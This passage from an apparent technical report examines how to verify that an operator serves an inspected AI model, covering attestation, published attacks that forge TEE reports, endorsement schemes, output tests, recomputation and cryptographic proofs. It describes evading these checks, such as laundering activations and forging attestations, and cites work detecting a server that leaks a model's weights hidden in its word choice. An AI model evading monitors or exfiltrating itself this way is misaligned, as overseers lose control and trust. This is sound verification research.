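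The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a wrong setting to servers with Google's TPU chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some of the code the model wrote had obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

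The third was in a compiler, the program that translates the engine's code into instructions for the chip. Claude's probabilities were 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits because the TPU handles those faster. Different steps could then give different results for which token was the most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had noticed this in December 2024 at temperature 0 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 it rewrote the sampling code, believed it had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate version of top-k, which sometimes returned completely wrong results.

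In the medicine example, the most probable token is "No", at 70%. If it were removed, the remaining three words would share that 70%, and "Yes" would rise from 9% to 30%.

The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. It also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. It then switched to an exact top-k and moved some more operations to 32 bits, which made the system slightly less efficient.

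Anthropic's own tests had missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not at first connect them with a load-balancing change that looked routine.

### The same model on different hosts

Customers who bought access to Claude through Amazon or Google had a different experience. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and the other two faults affected neither. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, each needing its own optimisations, and aims for the same quality on all of them. An attestation from an NVIDIA server would have given users no information about requests that went to TPUs.

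Open models leave more room for such differences, because any company can host them with its own engine and settings. Tinfoil says that people routinely report wide variation in test results between hosts, and suggests silent quantisation, shorter context windows and accidental misconfiguration as possible causes. Tinfoil sells a solution and gives no measurements, so its account is weaker evidence than Anthropic's figures. Still, an operator can introduce any of these problems while using the correct files. An inspector who has tested an open model at one host should repeat at least the main tests at the next, even if both report the same root hash.

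### Why a measurement identifies a faulty engine but not its fault

Attestation would have helped with some of Anthropic's faults more than others. Anthropic does not say whether the servers in the first case had different weights. If the weights were the same, the weight hash would have matched. A configuration hash that covered the context length would have differed, so a user's software could have refused the connection.

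The compiler bug would have passed every check, because a faulty release's hash is as stable as a sound one's. If the inspector had approved the faulty release, each server would have correctly reported running it. Reading the engine's source code might not have revealed the bug, since the error lay in how the compiler and its top-k operation handled that code. Engines that compile parts of themselves at startup are even harder to review, because the launch measurement covers the compiler and the source but not the instructions the compiler produces.

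The measurement becomes useful once somebody has found the fault. The inspector can withdraw approval of that engine version, and users' software will stop connecting to it. Anyone who has kept signed answers can pick out those that came from the faulty version. If the bug depends on batch size, these answers may be wrong, and narrowing them down would require the server to have also recorded the batch size.

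Finding the fault requires running the engine. An inspector can run it with batches of many sizes and compare its token probabilities with those from a slow, simple program that does the same arithmetic. Tests on a separate machine would still miss a routing error, which is why Anthropic decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, an inspector who sends 100 independent requests has a 45% chance of missing those servers. Sticky routing tends to send messages in the same conversation to the same servers, so sending 100 messages in one conversation is little more likely to reach the wrong servers than sending one.

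## Forged attestations, physical access and trust in foreign chips

Every check on the inspected model relies on a signature from a chip. An operator who obtains the signing key can forge a flawless attestation report for the 140 GB model while serving users a different model.

### When the operator owns the machine

A hospital that rents a confidential virtual machine for its patient records mostly fears hackers, other customers and rogue administrators, who usually attack through software. The cloud company has little use for the records and would lose business if anyone caught it opening servers to read them. A customer like this also has a contract and can go to court, as Flashbots, in *Where TEE Attestations Fall Short and Why Do TEEs Need Proof of Cloud*, points out. (Flashbots runs services for the Ethereum blockchain inside TEEs.)

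The user of an inspected model distrusts the company that owns the hardware. That company can take servers apart in private for as long as it likes, practise on spare ones, and buy whichever processor is easiest to attack. It only has to succeed once, because a stolen signing key works until somebody revokes it.

Although this user wants integrity rather than secrecy, the proof of integrity depends on the chip's signing key staying secret. Anyone who has the key can sign a forged attestation containing the approved measurement, a register value that matches the inspected root hash, and a field computed from the user's nonce and the operator's own connection key. The forgery passes all six checks made by the user's software. One stolen key is enough for a whole fleet of servers, because whoever has it can sign without the chip.

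### TEE.fail and the other attacks of 2025

In October 2025 researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that lets a server's owner extract such a key. It requires physical access and, according to The Hacker News (2025), off-the-shelf equipment that costs less than $1,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that a hobbyist could buy the parts second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost of a comparable set-up at around $170,000.

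On servers with fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors, researchers extracted the key that certifies a machine's attestation reports. The machines had Intel's fully trusted status, "UpToDate", so a check for old firmware would not have flagged them. The researchers could use the key to sign any report they liked for software running outside a TEE.

They also got past NVIDIA's attestation without a key from a GPU, by presenting a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. They then ran a web interface for a language model with no TEE protection. Because the processor's report was false, no measured software had checked that the GPU belonged to the machine that answered. A dishonest operator would want to do something very similar with the 140 GB model.

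On AMD's Zen 5 processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, but not AMD's attestation key. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that Intel's attestation keys are vulnerable to this kind of attack because they are held in main memory. On AMD's processors, reports would stay genuine, but an operator could still start the inspected model, obtain a report for it, extract the private key of the encrypted connection and use that key on a server with a cheaper model. The user would then be exposed to the relay attack that the key in the report is supposed to prevent.

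Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, appeared a few weeks earlier. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes both as specific to third-generation Xeon servers with an older type of memory, and says the TEE.fail attack concerns the fourth and fifth generations and Xeon 6. Both earlier attacks can expose the attestation keys of Intel's older SGX design. KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on Battering RAM, says the hardware for that attack costs under 50 euros.

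### Attacks published in 2026

Some newer attacks don't require opening the server. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract a secret from AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with the company's current TEE design. The chip derives its signing key for each firmware version from this secret, so anyone who has it can forge attestation reports for every version.

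AMD told Shen and Qin in April 2026 that it saw no need for action, because the attack starts from a flaw AMD had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* says that firmware updates have blocked this first step since 2021. The updates protect an owner who installs them, but Shen and Qin assume that the attacker reinstalls old firmware. The user's software can't detect this, because the forged report can state the newest version. An inspector who distrusts the operator should therefore refuse all Milan processors, whatever firmware they report.

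Fabricked is another software attack on AMD processors. Tom's Hardware reports that it lets a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge attestation reports. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes what appears to be the same flaw in some Zen 5 products and lists fixes. The firmware check is useful in this case because users can insist on the fixed firmware once a machine's owner can no longer produce a valid report for it without installing it.

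| Attack | Hardware | What the attacker needs | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Third-generation Intel Xeon | Physical access | Data from SGX, including attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | Third-generation Intel Xeon, among others | Physical access, under €50 of hardware | Access to read and change SGX memory |
| TEE.fail | Fifth-generation Intel Xeon, AMD Zen 5 | Physical access, under $1,000 of equipment | Intel attestation keys; keys of programs on AMD |
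| Shen and Qin's attack | AMD EPYC Milan | Control of the server's software and firmware | The secret behind all of a chip's signing keys |
| Fabricked | Some AMD Zen 5 products | Control of the server's software and firmware | Protected memory and forged reports |

### What the chip makers promise

Intel responded to TEE.fail by repeating that such physical attacks are out of scope. For WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) said it did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, because it had never promised that its memory encryption would stop them. Intel (2026) sets out what it promises for two modes. The logical mode combines encryption with access controls, and the cryptographic mode also stores a short code with each piece of memory to reveal changes.

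| Protection of memory against | Logical mode | Cryptographic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Software: reading, altering, or restoring old contents | Yes | Yes |
| Physical attack: reading | Partial | Partial |
| Physical attack: altering | No | Partial |
| Physical attack: restoring old contents | No | No |

Intel recommends the cryptographic mode as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It doesn't stop TEE.fail, which works by reading memory.

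AMD takes a similar position. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, it declines to release any mitigation for a physical attack because its published threat model excludes the attack. But AMD sometimes fixes physical attacks that it calls out of scope. It did so across four series of server processors for the attack in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), which could let someone run their own code on the security processor, the part of the chip that signs reports. NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks, according to Goodin's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025).

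Research prototypes have the same exclusion. Chantasantitam and colleagues built a system for attesting individual answers that comes close to what an inspector needs, but they exclude attacks on the memory connection and the physical swapping of GPUs. Their experiments show that the software works and how much overhead it adds, but not that it would withstand such attacks by the operator.

Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them a firmware update can't repair the weakness behind TEE.fail, because the memory encryption is built into the processor. They trace the weakness to Intel's decision to give up stronger encryption so that SGX could protect up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 MB. A server for a 140 GB model needs the larger amount. Sakurai concludes that it is unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes in 2026. Hardening Intel's attestation software wouldn't be enough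 either, since Chuang and colleagues also extracted a blockchain network's master key directly from a protected program, without using an attestation key.

Intel advises anyone relying on an attestation report to understand how the machine that produced it is physically protected. Ordinary reports don't include this information, so several groups have tried to add it.

### Endorsement by the data centre

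Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, propose Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which combines evidence from the processor with evidence from the building's owner. The second part comes from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security component that records what a computer loaded at startup and signs the record. When the customer controls the server's software, the procedure is:

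1. At startup, the TPM records hashes of the firmware and the software that runs virtual machines.
2. The TPM holds a signing key that it will use only if those hashes have their approved values. The data centre's owner certifies the TPM as its own.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the TPM's public key into its own attestation report.
4. The user's software sends a nonce, receives both reports, and checks that the nonce, the key and the overlapping measurements match.

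The scheme is meant to expose someone who runs the virtual machine in a basement and borrows a TPM report from a respectable data centre, because the virtual machine's own report would contain the hash of the wrong TPM key. Rezabek and colleagues built a version on Google's cloud and proved it secure, assuming that nobody can forge the processor's signature. It may not withstand TEE.fail, since someone with a stolen Intel key could apparently rent a server in the data centre and write the hash of that server's TPM key into a forged report.

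A more basic problem is that DCEA treats the data centre as "a disinterested, mutually trusted third party". Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would lose far more from a damaged reputation than it could gain by tampering with a machine. That argument is reasonable when a small company rents servers from Google, but the operator of the 140 GB model runs its own data centre, so it would be vouching for itself. It could make its claim more credible by moving the model to a cloud company with no stake in the answers. Users would then have to judge only whether the two companies might collude.

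### Endorsement of the chip

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE) are simpler. Every attestation report from an Intel server comes with an identifier for that machine. The owner signs a statement that it owns the machine with this identifier, and the user's software checks that the identifier in the statement matches the one that came with the report. A report signed with a key stolen from a machine elsewhere fails this check, because Intel's certificate ties the key to that other machine.

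*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, draft, July 2026) defines the file format. A post on Intel's forum, *Platform Ownership Endorsements* (Benny_Intel), announces the first version of a tool that extracts the identifiers. Sakurai's TEE Anchor does much the same across Intel, AMD and Arm processors, and adds about 5 milliseconds to verification. AMD already has its own variant, which lets a registered cloud company's machines sign reports with a key that identifies the company.

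An endorsement identifies a machine's owner but doesn't show that the owner is honest. If the operator endorses its own servers, the endorsement confirms only that the company being checked has physical control of them. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with access to the endorsing organisation's machines. Flashbots warns that a malicious data centre could give an endorsed machine to an accomplice without resetting its identity, and the machine would keep producing valid evidence elsewhere.

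The Proof of Cloud Alliance relies less on the owner's word. Sakurai describes a public register, run by several independent organisations, that links chips to physical locations. Before a machine can join, members may visit it in person or attach tamper-evident radio tags, and a majority must approve the entry. Sakurai regards this as costly compared with letting each organisation vouch for its own machines. However, it gives an inspected model independent checks on its hardware, which the other schemes lack.

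| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Value if the operator owns the building |
|---|---|---|
| DCEA | The data centre's owner, through a TPM | Little, because the operator vouches for itself |
| POE and TEE Anchor | Usually the machine's owner | Little, unless somebody else signs |
| AMD's key for cloud companies | A cloud company registered with AMD | Little, if the operator is that company |
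| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, after a visit or similar evidence | Some, for as long as nobody opens the machine afterwards |

### Revocation

Intel and AMD can revoke a stolen key's certificate, which invalidates every forged report signed with it, but they first have to learn of the theft. Academic researchers who extract a key tell the manufacturer. An operator who has extracted one from its own server will not, and its forged reports will have the same form as genuine ones.

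The inspector might still catch the operator, because reports signed with one stolen key all identify the same machine. If users sent their reports to the inspector, it might notice that one machine seemed to be answering far more questions than its GPUs could handle. The operator could hide this by extracting keys from more machines, at little extra cost once it had the equipment.

Sakurai notes that revocation by the manufacturer can be slow, because somebody must report the problem and wait for the company to act. In TEE Anchor, the organisation that endorsed a machine can publish its own revocation. POE has no built-in way to withdraw a single endorsement, but the signer can revoke the certificate behind a whole batch, or the owner can reset the machine to give it a new identity. Otherwise, an endorsement remains valid until it expires. Intel's software sets a default lifetime of five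 years, and Bronk and colleagues recommend a short lifetime.

They also allow someone other than the owner to sign, such as a service acting on the owner's behalf. An inspector could use this option to sign endorsements only for machines it has visited, and let each endorsement expire after a month.

### Seals and joint custody

A visit proves little if the operator can open the server the next day. The inspector would therefore want a *tamper-evident enclosure*, a case that nobody can open without leaving a mark. One possible procedure is:

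1. The inspector and the operator open the server together and look for added hardware.
2. They reset the processor's identity, so that a key stolen earlier belongs to an identity that no longer has an endorsement.
3. They seal the server and record its new identity.
4. The inspector signs a short-lived endorsement and renews it only after checking the seal.

Step 2 has to come before step 3, because the operator may have extracted a key before the inspector arrived. Intel offers such a reset, but no reset would help with AMD's Milan chips, because the secret that Shen and Qin extracted from them is permanently stored in the hardware.

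Seals also reveal an attack only after it has happened. If the inspector checks them once a month, an operator could break one the day after a visit, extract the key, and forge reports for almost a month. Cameras or electronic seals that report continuously would shorten this period, though the operator could try to interfere with them too.

Repairs are a practical difficulty because somebody from the inspector's side has to attend them. Intel's TEEs require at least eight memory modules per server, so a hundred servers have at least 800. If 1% of these fail each year, memory alone requires at least eight attended repairs a year. That is manageable for one data centre, but hard for a service spread over dozens.

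Under joint custody, the server room might have two locks, with the operator holding one key and the inspector the other, so that neither could reach the machine alone. This would protect the operator too, because an inspector with unsupervised access could use TEE.fail to steal secret weights. A neutral company or country could also host the servers, which would make DCEA's assumption of a disinterested data centre more realistic. But the host could then switch the service off, and many operators would refuse to give anyone that power.

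### Requiring several makes of chip to agree

Another reply is to require evidence from more than one manufacturer, as Apple does for the most sensitive parts of its cloud service, so that a flaw in a single make of chip is not enough. For the 140 GB model, one server might use Intel processors and another AMD processors. Both would run the inspected model on the same question, and the user's software would accept the answer only if they agreed. (Small rounding differences between servers would complicate the comparison.)

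Suppose the operator has a probability $p$ of being able to break any given make, independently of the others. With $n$ makes, a false answer requires breaking all of them, which has a probability of

$$p^n.$$

But each server holds a complete copy of the weights, so breaking any one of them is enough to leak a secret model. The probability of that is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 10%, the two risks move in opposite directions:

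| Makes of chip that must agree | Chance that the operator can fake an answer | Chance that the weights can leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27% |

If the weights are public, leaking them doesn't matter, but every answer still requires several times the computing, and users' questions would still be exposed to whichever chip was weakest. A developer with secret weights could instead split the model between chips from different manufacturers, so that one compromised chip would leak only part of it. But every part would affect the answer, so a false result from any chip could spoil it.

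The figures for integrity are also too optimistic. TEE.fail works on Intel and AMD processors, so an operator who owns both kinds of server can attack them with similar equipment. Using two vendors' chips in the same server protects even less if one chip's attestation depends on the other's. The researchers needed only a stolen Intel key to misuse a genuine NVIDIA report, so requiring attestations from both Intel and NVIDIA chips did not provide an independent check.

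Requiring several makes of chip is most useful against independent flaws, such as a bug in one company's firmware. It mainly makes an attack harder for an owner with physical access.

### Who holds the root keys

A government may also doubt an attestation report because it distrusts the chip's manufacturer as well as the operator. Each manufacturer controls the root certificate for its own chips, and Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American. Whoever holds a root key can certify a chip that does not exist and sign reports in its name. Sakurai adds that the manufacturer knows a machine's attestation key, or the secret from which the key is derived. The manufacturer could therefore forge a report from that machine without touching it.

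Rezabek and colleagues treat the manufacturer as trustworthy, as most work on TEEs does, and don't try to defend against a back door in the chip. A company choosing a cloud service can usually accept that assumption, but it is riskier for two rival states, because either could order a manufacturer on its territory to cooperate in secret.

Suppose country A serves a model and country B wants proof that it is the one both sides inspected. What B has to worry about depends on where the chips come from:

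| Origin of the chips | B's problem | A's problem |
|---|---|---|
| A | A's government could have the manufacturer forge reports or build in a back door | None from a foreign manufacturer |
| B | A has the machines and can attack them physically | B's manufacturer may have hidden a back door that leaks the weights |
| A third country | A can attack the machines, and may also influence the manufacturer | The third country may have built in a back door |
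| One server from A and one from B, with matching answers required | A has to defeat B's chip, but owns the machine it sits in | B's chip may leak the weights |

In the first case, B has almost no reason to accept the reports. China would be in this position if an American company offered it attestation from American chips, and so would the United States if a Chinese company offered it attestation from Chinese chips. The second case is better for B, but A can have a national laboratory attack the chips, and even hobbyists can afford the equipment for TEE.fail. Shen and Qin, who work at an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reported the flaw they found in AMD's chips, but a laboratory working for an intelligence agency might keep such a flaw secret.

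A may also want to protect its chip-making secrets, but B can't have confidence in A's chip unless A reveals how it works. The fourth arrangement requires A to give foreign hardware access to the weights. Either government may decide that the proof isn't worth the exposure.

### What a state with its own chips could offer

A state that uses domestic chips could publish the design and let the other side take sample chips apart to check them against it. This would help detect a back door built into every chip, but not do much to detect one built into only a few. A random sample would probably miss those few, and the state could use them to sign all its false reports.

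It could also give up control of the keys. Flashbots suggests generating a chip's root key from a *physical unclonable function*, a circuit whose output depends on tiny accidental differences between chips. The manufacturer then wouldn't have to choose or store the key. B's inspectors could attend when each chip produced its key, record the public half, and afterwards accept reports only from chips on their list. A could no longer use its root certificate to pass off nonexistent chips as real. B would still need to know that the circuit has no hidden way to reveal the key, and that nobody extracts it later.

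For today's hardware, Chuang and colleagues describe a simpler version that uses a list of individual processors known to be in secure places. Two rival states would have to agree on what counts as secure, so they would again need seals, joint custody or a neutral host.

### Attestation in international agreements

Two of the proposals for verifying international AI agreements use attestation much as it is used here. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an estimate of one to four years, which seems plausible for the software, since Tinfoil and others already run most of it. The paper leaves open whether existing chips can be made secure enough, a question TEE.fail partly answers. No update can repair the memory encryption on the Intel processors it affects, so a state would need either new processors or physical control over the old ones.

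*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is right to separate today's commercial TEEs from attestation that could withstand a state with physical access, but its view that the gap between them is narrowing seems less well supported. The cost of one kind of physical attack has fallen from a reported $170,000 to under $1,000, and in 2026 researchers added attacks that need no physical access. The new endorsement schemes are evidence that the gap is narrowing, but they assume that whoever guards the building is honest.

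An agreement could still use today's attestation to check companies when both governments want those companies to comply. A company that wants to save money by serving a smaller model might not risk breaking into its own sealed servers, particularly if its government would prosecute it. If the government itself wants to cheat, it can help the company break the seals. The other side will then need evidence that doesn't depend on those chips, such as the results of rerunning a sample of prompts on machines it controls.

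## Checks that need no trusted chip: output tests, recomputation and cryptographic proofs

Someone who trusts neither the operator nor its chips can test the model's answers, rerun it elsewhere, or ask the operator for a mathematical proof.

### Testing the answers alone

Language models have recognisable writing styles. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a trained classifier identified which model wrote a text about 98% of the time when the candidates were quite different, and about 80% of the time when they were larger and smaller models from the same series.

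Quantisation is much harder to detect from a model's text. Cai and colleagues collected 11,000 answers from each version of four models, with 7 to 72 billion weights, and trained four kinds of classifier to tell the originals from 8-bit copies. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, where guessing would give 50%. When asked, the models usually named their family and developer correctly, but they gave correct answers about their size or quantisation less than 5% of the time. An operator can also put a false name in the system prompt.

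A statistical test can pool weak evidence from many answers. The tester collects a set $A$ of the operator's answers and a set $B$ from a trusted copy of the model, and computes

$$D = \bar{k}(A,A) + \bar{k}(B,B) - 2\,\bar{k}(A,B),$$

where $\bar{k}$ is the average number of positions at which two answers have the same token. If both sets come from the same model, answers agree across the sets as often as within them, and $D$ is close to zero. To find out how large $D$ can get by chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recomputes it.

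Cai and colleagues set this test to wrongly flag 5% of honest operators. When a fifth of the answers came from an 8-bit copy of the model, the test still flagged the operator only about 5% of the time, so it could not detect the substitution. On smaller models, it caught fewer than 20% of cases even when every answer came from the copy.

An honest operator can also fail the test, because the same model behaves slightly differently on different hosts. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several services and to their own copies of two models, always taking the most likely token. The services' answers never matched the local ones exactly.

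Benchmark scores hardly help either. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on the MMLU exam, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. Kadadekar found that a model's refusals can fall sharply while its general quality remains good, so a good score does not show that the inspector's safety findings still apply.

Token probabilities are a stronger signal. Some providers return the probability that the model gave each token, and a tester can compare these with the probabilities from a reference copy. Quantisation shifts them even when the text stays the same. Cai and colleagues consider this the best of the software methods, but still not accurate enough, because the probabilities also vary somewhat between GPUs and inference engines. In March 2025, seven of the 11 providers they surveyed released some token probabilities. A provider can stop releasing them at any time, or return genuine values only when it suspects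 a test.

### Recomputing an answer with the weights

More recent methods are more sensitive because the checker has the weights and, in some cases, extra data from the operator. The checker runs the question and the finished answer through the model. This is much faster than generating the answer, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel. Rounding differs between machines, so the checker has to decide how large a discrepancy an honest server could produce.

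In a method called TOPLOC, the operator attaches a fingerprint of the largest values in the model's last *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. According to Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, the fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 KB for a 1,000-token answer. The checker reruns the text and compares the resulting activations with the fingerprint, allowing for small differences. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, say that this can reveal a change of model, prompt or number format.

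Checking only a fingerprint leaves a loophole that Song calls laundering. The operator can generate an answer with a cheaper model, then run the inspected model once over the finished text to get genuine activations. To catch this, the checker must also determine whether the inspected model would have generated that text.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) does this with a random seed that the operator and the checker share. In the earlier example about two medicines, the model gave "No" a probability of 70%, "Ask" 20% and "Yes" 9%. Suppose the engine draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and answers "No" below 0.70, "Ask" from there to 0.90, and "Yes" from there to 0.99. If the seed gives $u = 0.35$, every honest server answers "No". If it gives $u = 0.7001$, rounding could move the boundary slightly, so the checker should accept "No" or "Ask", but not "Yes".

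*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise. Honest servers compute slightly different probabilities $p$ for the same text. The chance that an honest server produces token $t$ from a fixed $u$ is

$$\Pr(t \mid u) = \Pr_{p}\big[\mathrm{draw}(p, u) = t\big].$$

If this is almost zero for a token, the token needs another explanation. Rinberg and colleagues wanted to detect a server that leaks its own weights by hiding them in its choice of words, but the same calculation also detects a substituted model.

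*DiFR* comes in two versions. Token-DiFR compares only the tokens, so the operator can keep its standard inference software and send no extra data. It reliably detects wrong configurations in batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, but the result covers the whole batch and doesn't identify which answer was wrong. Activation-DiFR compares compressed activations, needs no shared seed, and can detect small quantisation errors from a single token. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both when the stakes are high, because Token-DiFR checks the choice of words and Activation-DiFR checks the model's arithmetic.

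Users of closed models can't run these checks because they lack the weights, the operator's hidden system prompt and often the seed. An inspector who holds the weights could run the checks for them if users forwarded their answers and fingerprints and the operator disclosed the rest of the prompt. The operator could give an inspector's test questions special treatment, but it couldn't do so for users' conversations if it had already answered before anyone chose which ones to check. The inspector would need enough GPUs to run the 140 GB model, and would have to read users' conversations. Two rival states could rerun samples in a building that both guard, if the state that owns the weights agreed to bring them there.

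Another approach leaves the heavy work on an untrusted GPU and has a processor's TEE check it. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, build on a shortcut called Freivalds' algorithm. The GPU claims that multiplying the tables of numbers $A$ and $B$ gives $C$. The TEE picks a random column of numbers $r$ and tests whether

$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

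For tables with 8,192 rows and columns, the full product takes about 550 billion multiplications and the test about 200 million. A wrong $C$ passes the test only if its errors happen to cancel for that $r$. The method works with any GPU, and Chen and colleagues ran it on models with 3 to 14 billion weights. The method still relies on the processor, whose signing key the machine's owner may be able to extract.

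### Proving an answer without revealing the weights

A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Here the secret is the weights $W$. The operator first publishes a commitment to them. For each answer $y$ to a question $x$, it then proves that it knows weights $W$ and a random value $\rho$ for which

$$\mathrm{com} = \mathrm{Commit}(W; \rho) \quad\text{and}\quad y = F(W, x, s).$$

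$F$ is the calculation that the model performs, and $s$ is the sampling seed. Anyone can check the proof later, without the weights and without rerunning the model. The details vary, but the procedure is roughly this:

1. The operator runs the model, records the intermediate numbers and commits to the record.
2. It expresses the rules of the calculation as equations between polynomials built from those numbers.
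3. A hash of everything committed so far determines a random point, so the operator can't choose a convenient one.
4. The operator gives the polynomials' values at that point, with evidence that they match the commitments, and the checker tests the equations there.

One point is enough because two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points. With $2^{124}$ possible points and a degree of about a million, a false equation passes with probability roughly $2^{-104}$.

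### What full proofs cost

Solberg (2026, *Sable*) produced proofs for complete replies from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. Each proof covers every generated token, the sampling and the stopping rule. Proving a reply of 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one GPU, which would cost 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. Across the tests, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

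These proofs work with whole numbers and keep only the remainder after division by a large prime. If the prime were 7, 3 × 5 would leave a remainder of 1, and a dishonest operator could record the product as 1 instead of 15. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, and Solberg limits the intermediate values so that no false result can pass this way.

The served model must also use whole numbers, because ordinary floating-point results change with the hardware and the batch. Solberg therefore converts the model into an integer version. For Qwen2.5-32B, the integer version and the 16-bit original gave the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. The integer versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of their originals on two benchmarks. An inspector should test the integer version directly, as with any other quantised copy.

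Anthropic released a system called FlashProve in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money. A proof from the original provider would expose the substitution. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) points out that such proofs could also reveal tampering by insiders, which gives developers their own reason to want them.

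FlashProve handles a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 401 billion weights and uses 16 billion of them for each token. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the most likely continuation of the preceding text. It can optionally check every token of a stored reply, but to a looser standard. Neither method checks random sampling, and a reply that the operator cut short still passes the check.

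| System | Model | Proving speed | Proof size | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 388 s per inference | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights | 111 tokens per second, in batches | 18.8 MB | Yes |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 450 s per answer | 8 MiB | Yes |

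Each of Sable's proofs reveals a little about the model's weights, so they are suitable for open models, whose weights are already public. Solberg estimates that an outsider could recover a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs.

### Proving a random sample of the work

FlashProve-Next is by an independent researcher, not Anthropic. Its main advantage is that the server keeps its normal floating-point engine. The operator publishes a commitment to the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. After each answer, a background program commits to the values recorded during the run and randomly picks some blocks of computation and some generated tokens. It then proves that each chosen block is correct within a set rounding error and that each chosen token follows the sampling rule.

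As with the sampled checks on fine-tuning, a few random checks are enough to expose large-scale cheating. If half of the computation is wrong, each check has an even chance of missing the errors, so ten checks would all miss them about once in a thousand times. But a dishonest operator can alter its commitments slightly and try again until the randomly chosen checks miss the errors. Song allows for about a billion ($2^{30}$) such attempts and uses 51 checks in each of three categories, which reduces the operator's total chance of success to about $2^{30} \times 2^{-51} = 2^{-21}$, or one in two million.

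With these settings, a proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took about 450 seconds of GPU time, plus two minutes of preparation. Generating the answer took 5.5 seconds. Song suggests proving about 1% of answers, chosen after the operator has committed to all of them. In a test with fewer checks, the verifier accepted an honest answer and rejected 13 kinds of cheating, including quantised weights, a shortened context and an altered hidden prompt.

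Under the default threshold, the operator can skip just under half of the computation in each category, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and every answer will still pass. Song argues that ordinary cost-cutting exceeds this threshold, because switching to a smaller model makes practically all of the computation wrong. Lowering the threshold to 10% would require 336 checks in each category. Proving time grows roughly in proportion to the number of checks, so the proof for the small model would take about 50 minutes.

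An operator can change what the model says by altering much less. Replacing "No" with "Yes" in the medicine example changes one token, and Song says the system does not prevent small changes to the output. FlashProve-Next therefore provides good evidence against wholesale substitution but weak evidence against selective editing. Its first version also does not cover user-chosen sampling settings or filters that run as separate models.

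### Cheaper proofs that need access to the model

TensorCommitments is much faster because it doesn't prove the whole calculation. The operator commits to the model's activations, then opens the commitment at selected layers when the user's software requests it. For the open model LLaMA2, the operator's work took 0.97% as long as running the model, and the user's check took 0.12% as long.

The design's low overhead comes with weaker guarantees. It reveals the model to the user, so it is unsuitable for closed weights. Someone also has to generate the system's public parameters and keep the secret used to create them hidden, because anyone who knew it could forge openings. Baser and colleagues state that detection of wrong answers is statistical and depends on which layers the user picks. Their commitments use elliptic curves, so the recently reported weakness could affect them. Sable and both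 FlashProve systems rely on hashes instead.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) makes a similar trade. The server commits to all the activations of Llama-2-7B in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the activations along a path through the network and the weights that connect them. The proof is about 3.4 MB. The method assumes that activations from a genuine run can be distinguished from those of a false one, whereas zkLLM's guarantee is cryptographic.

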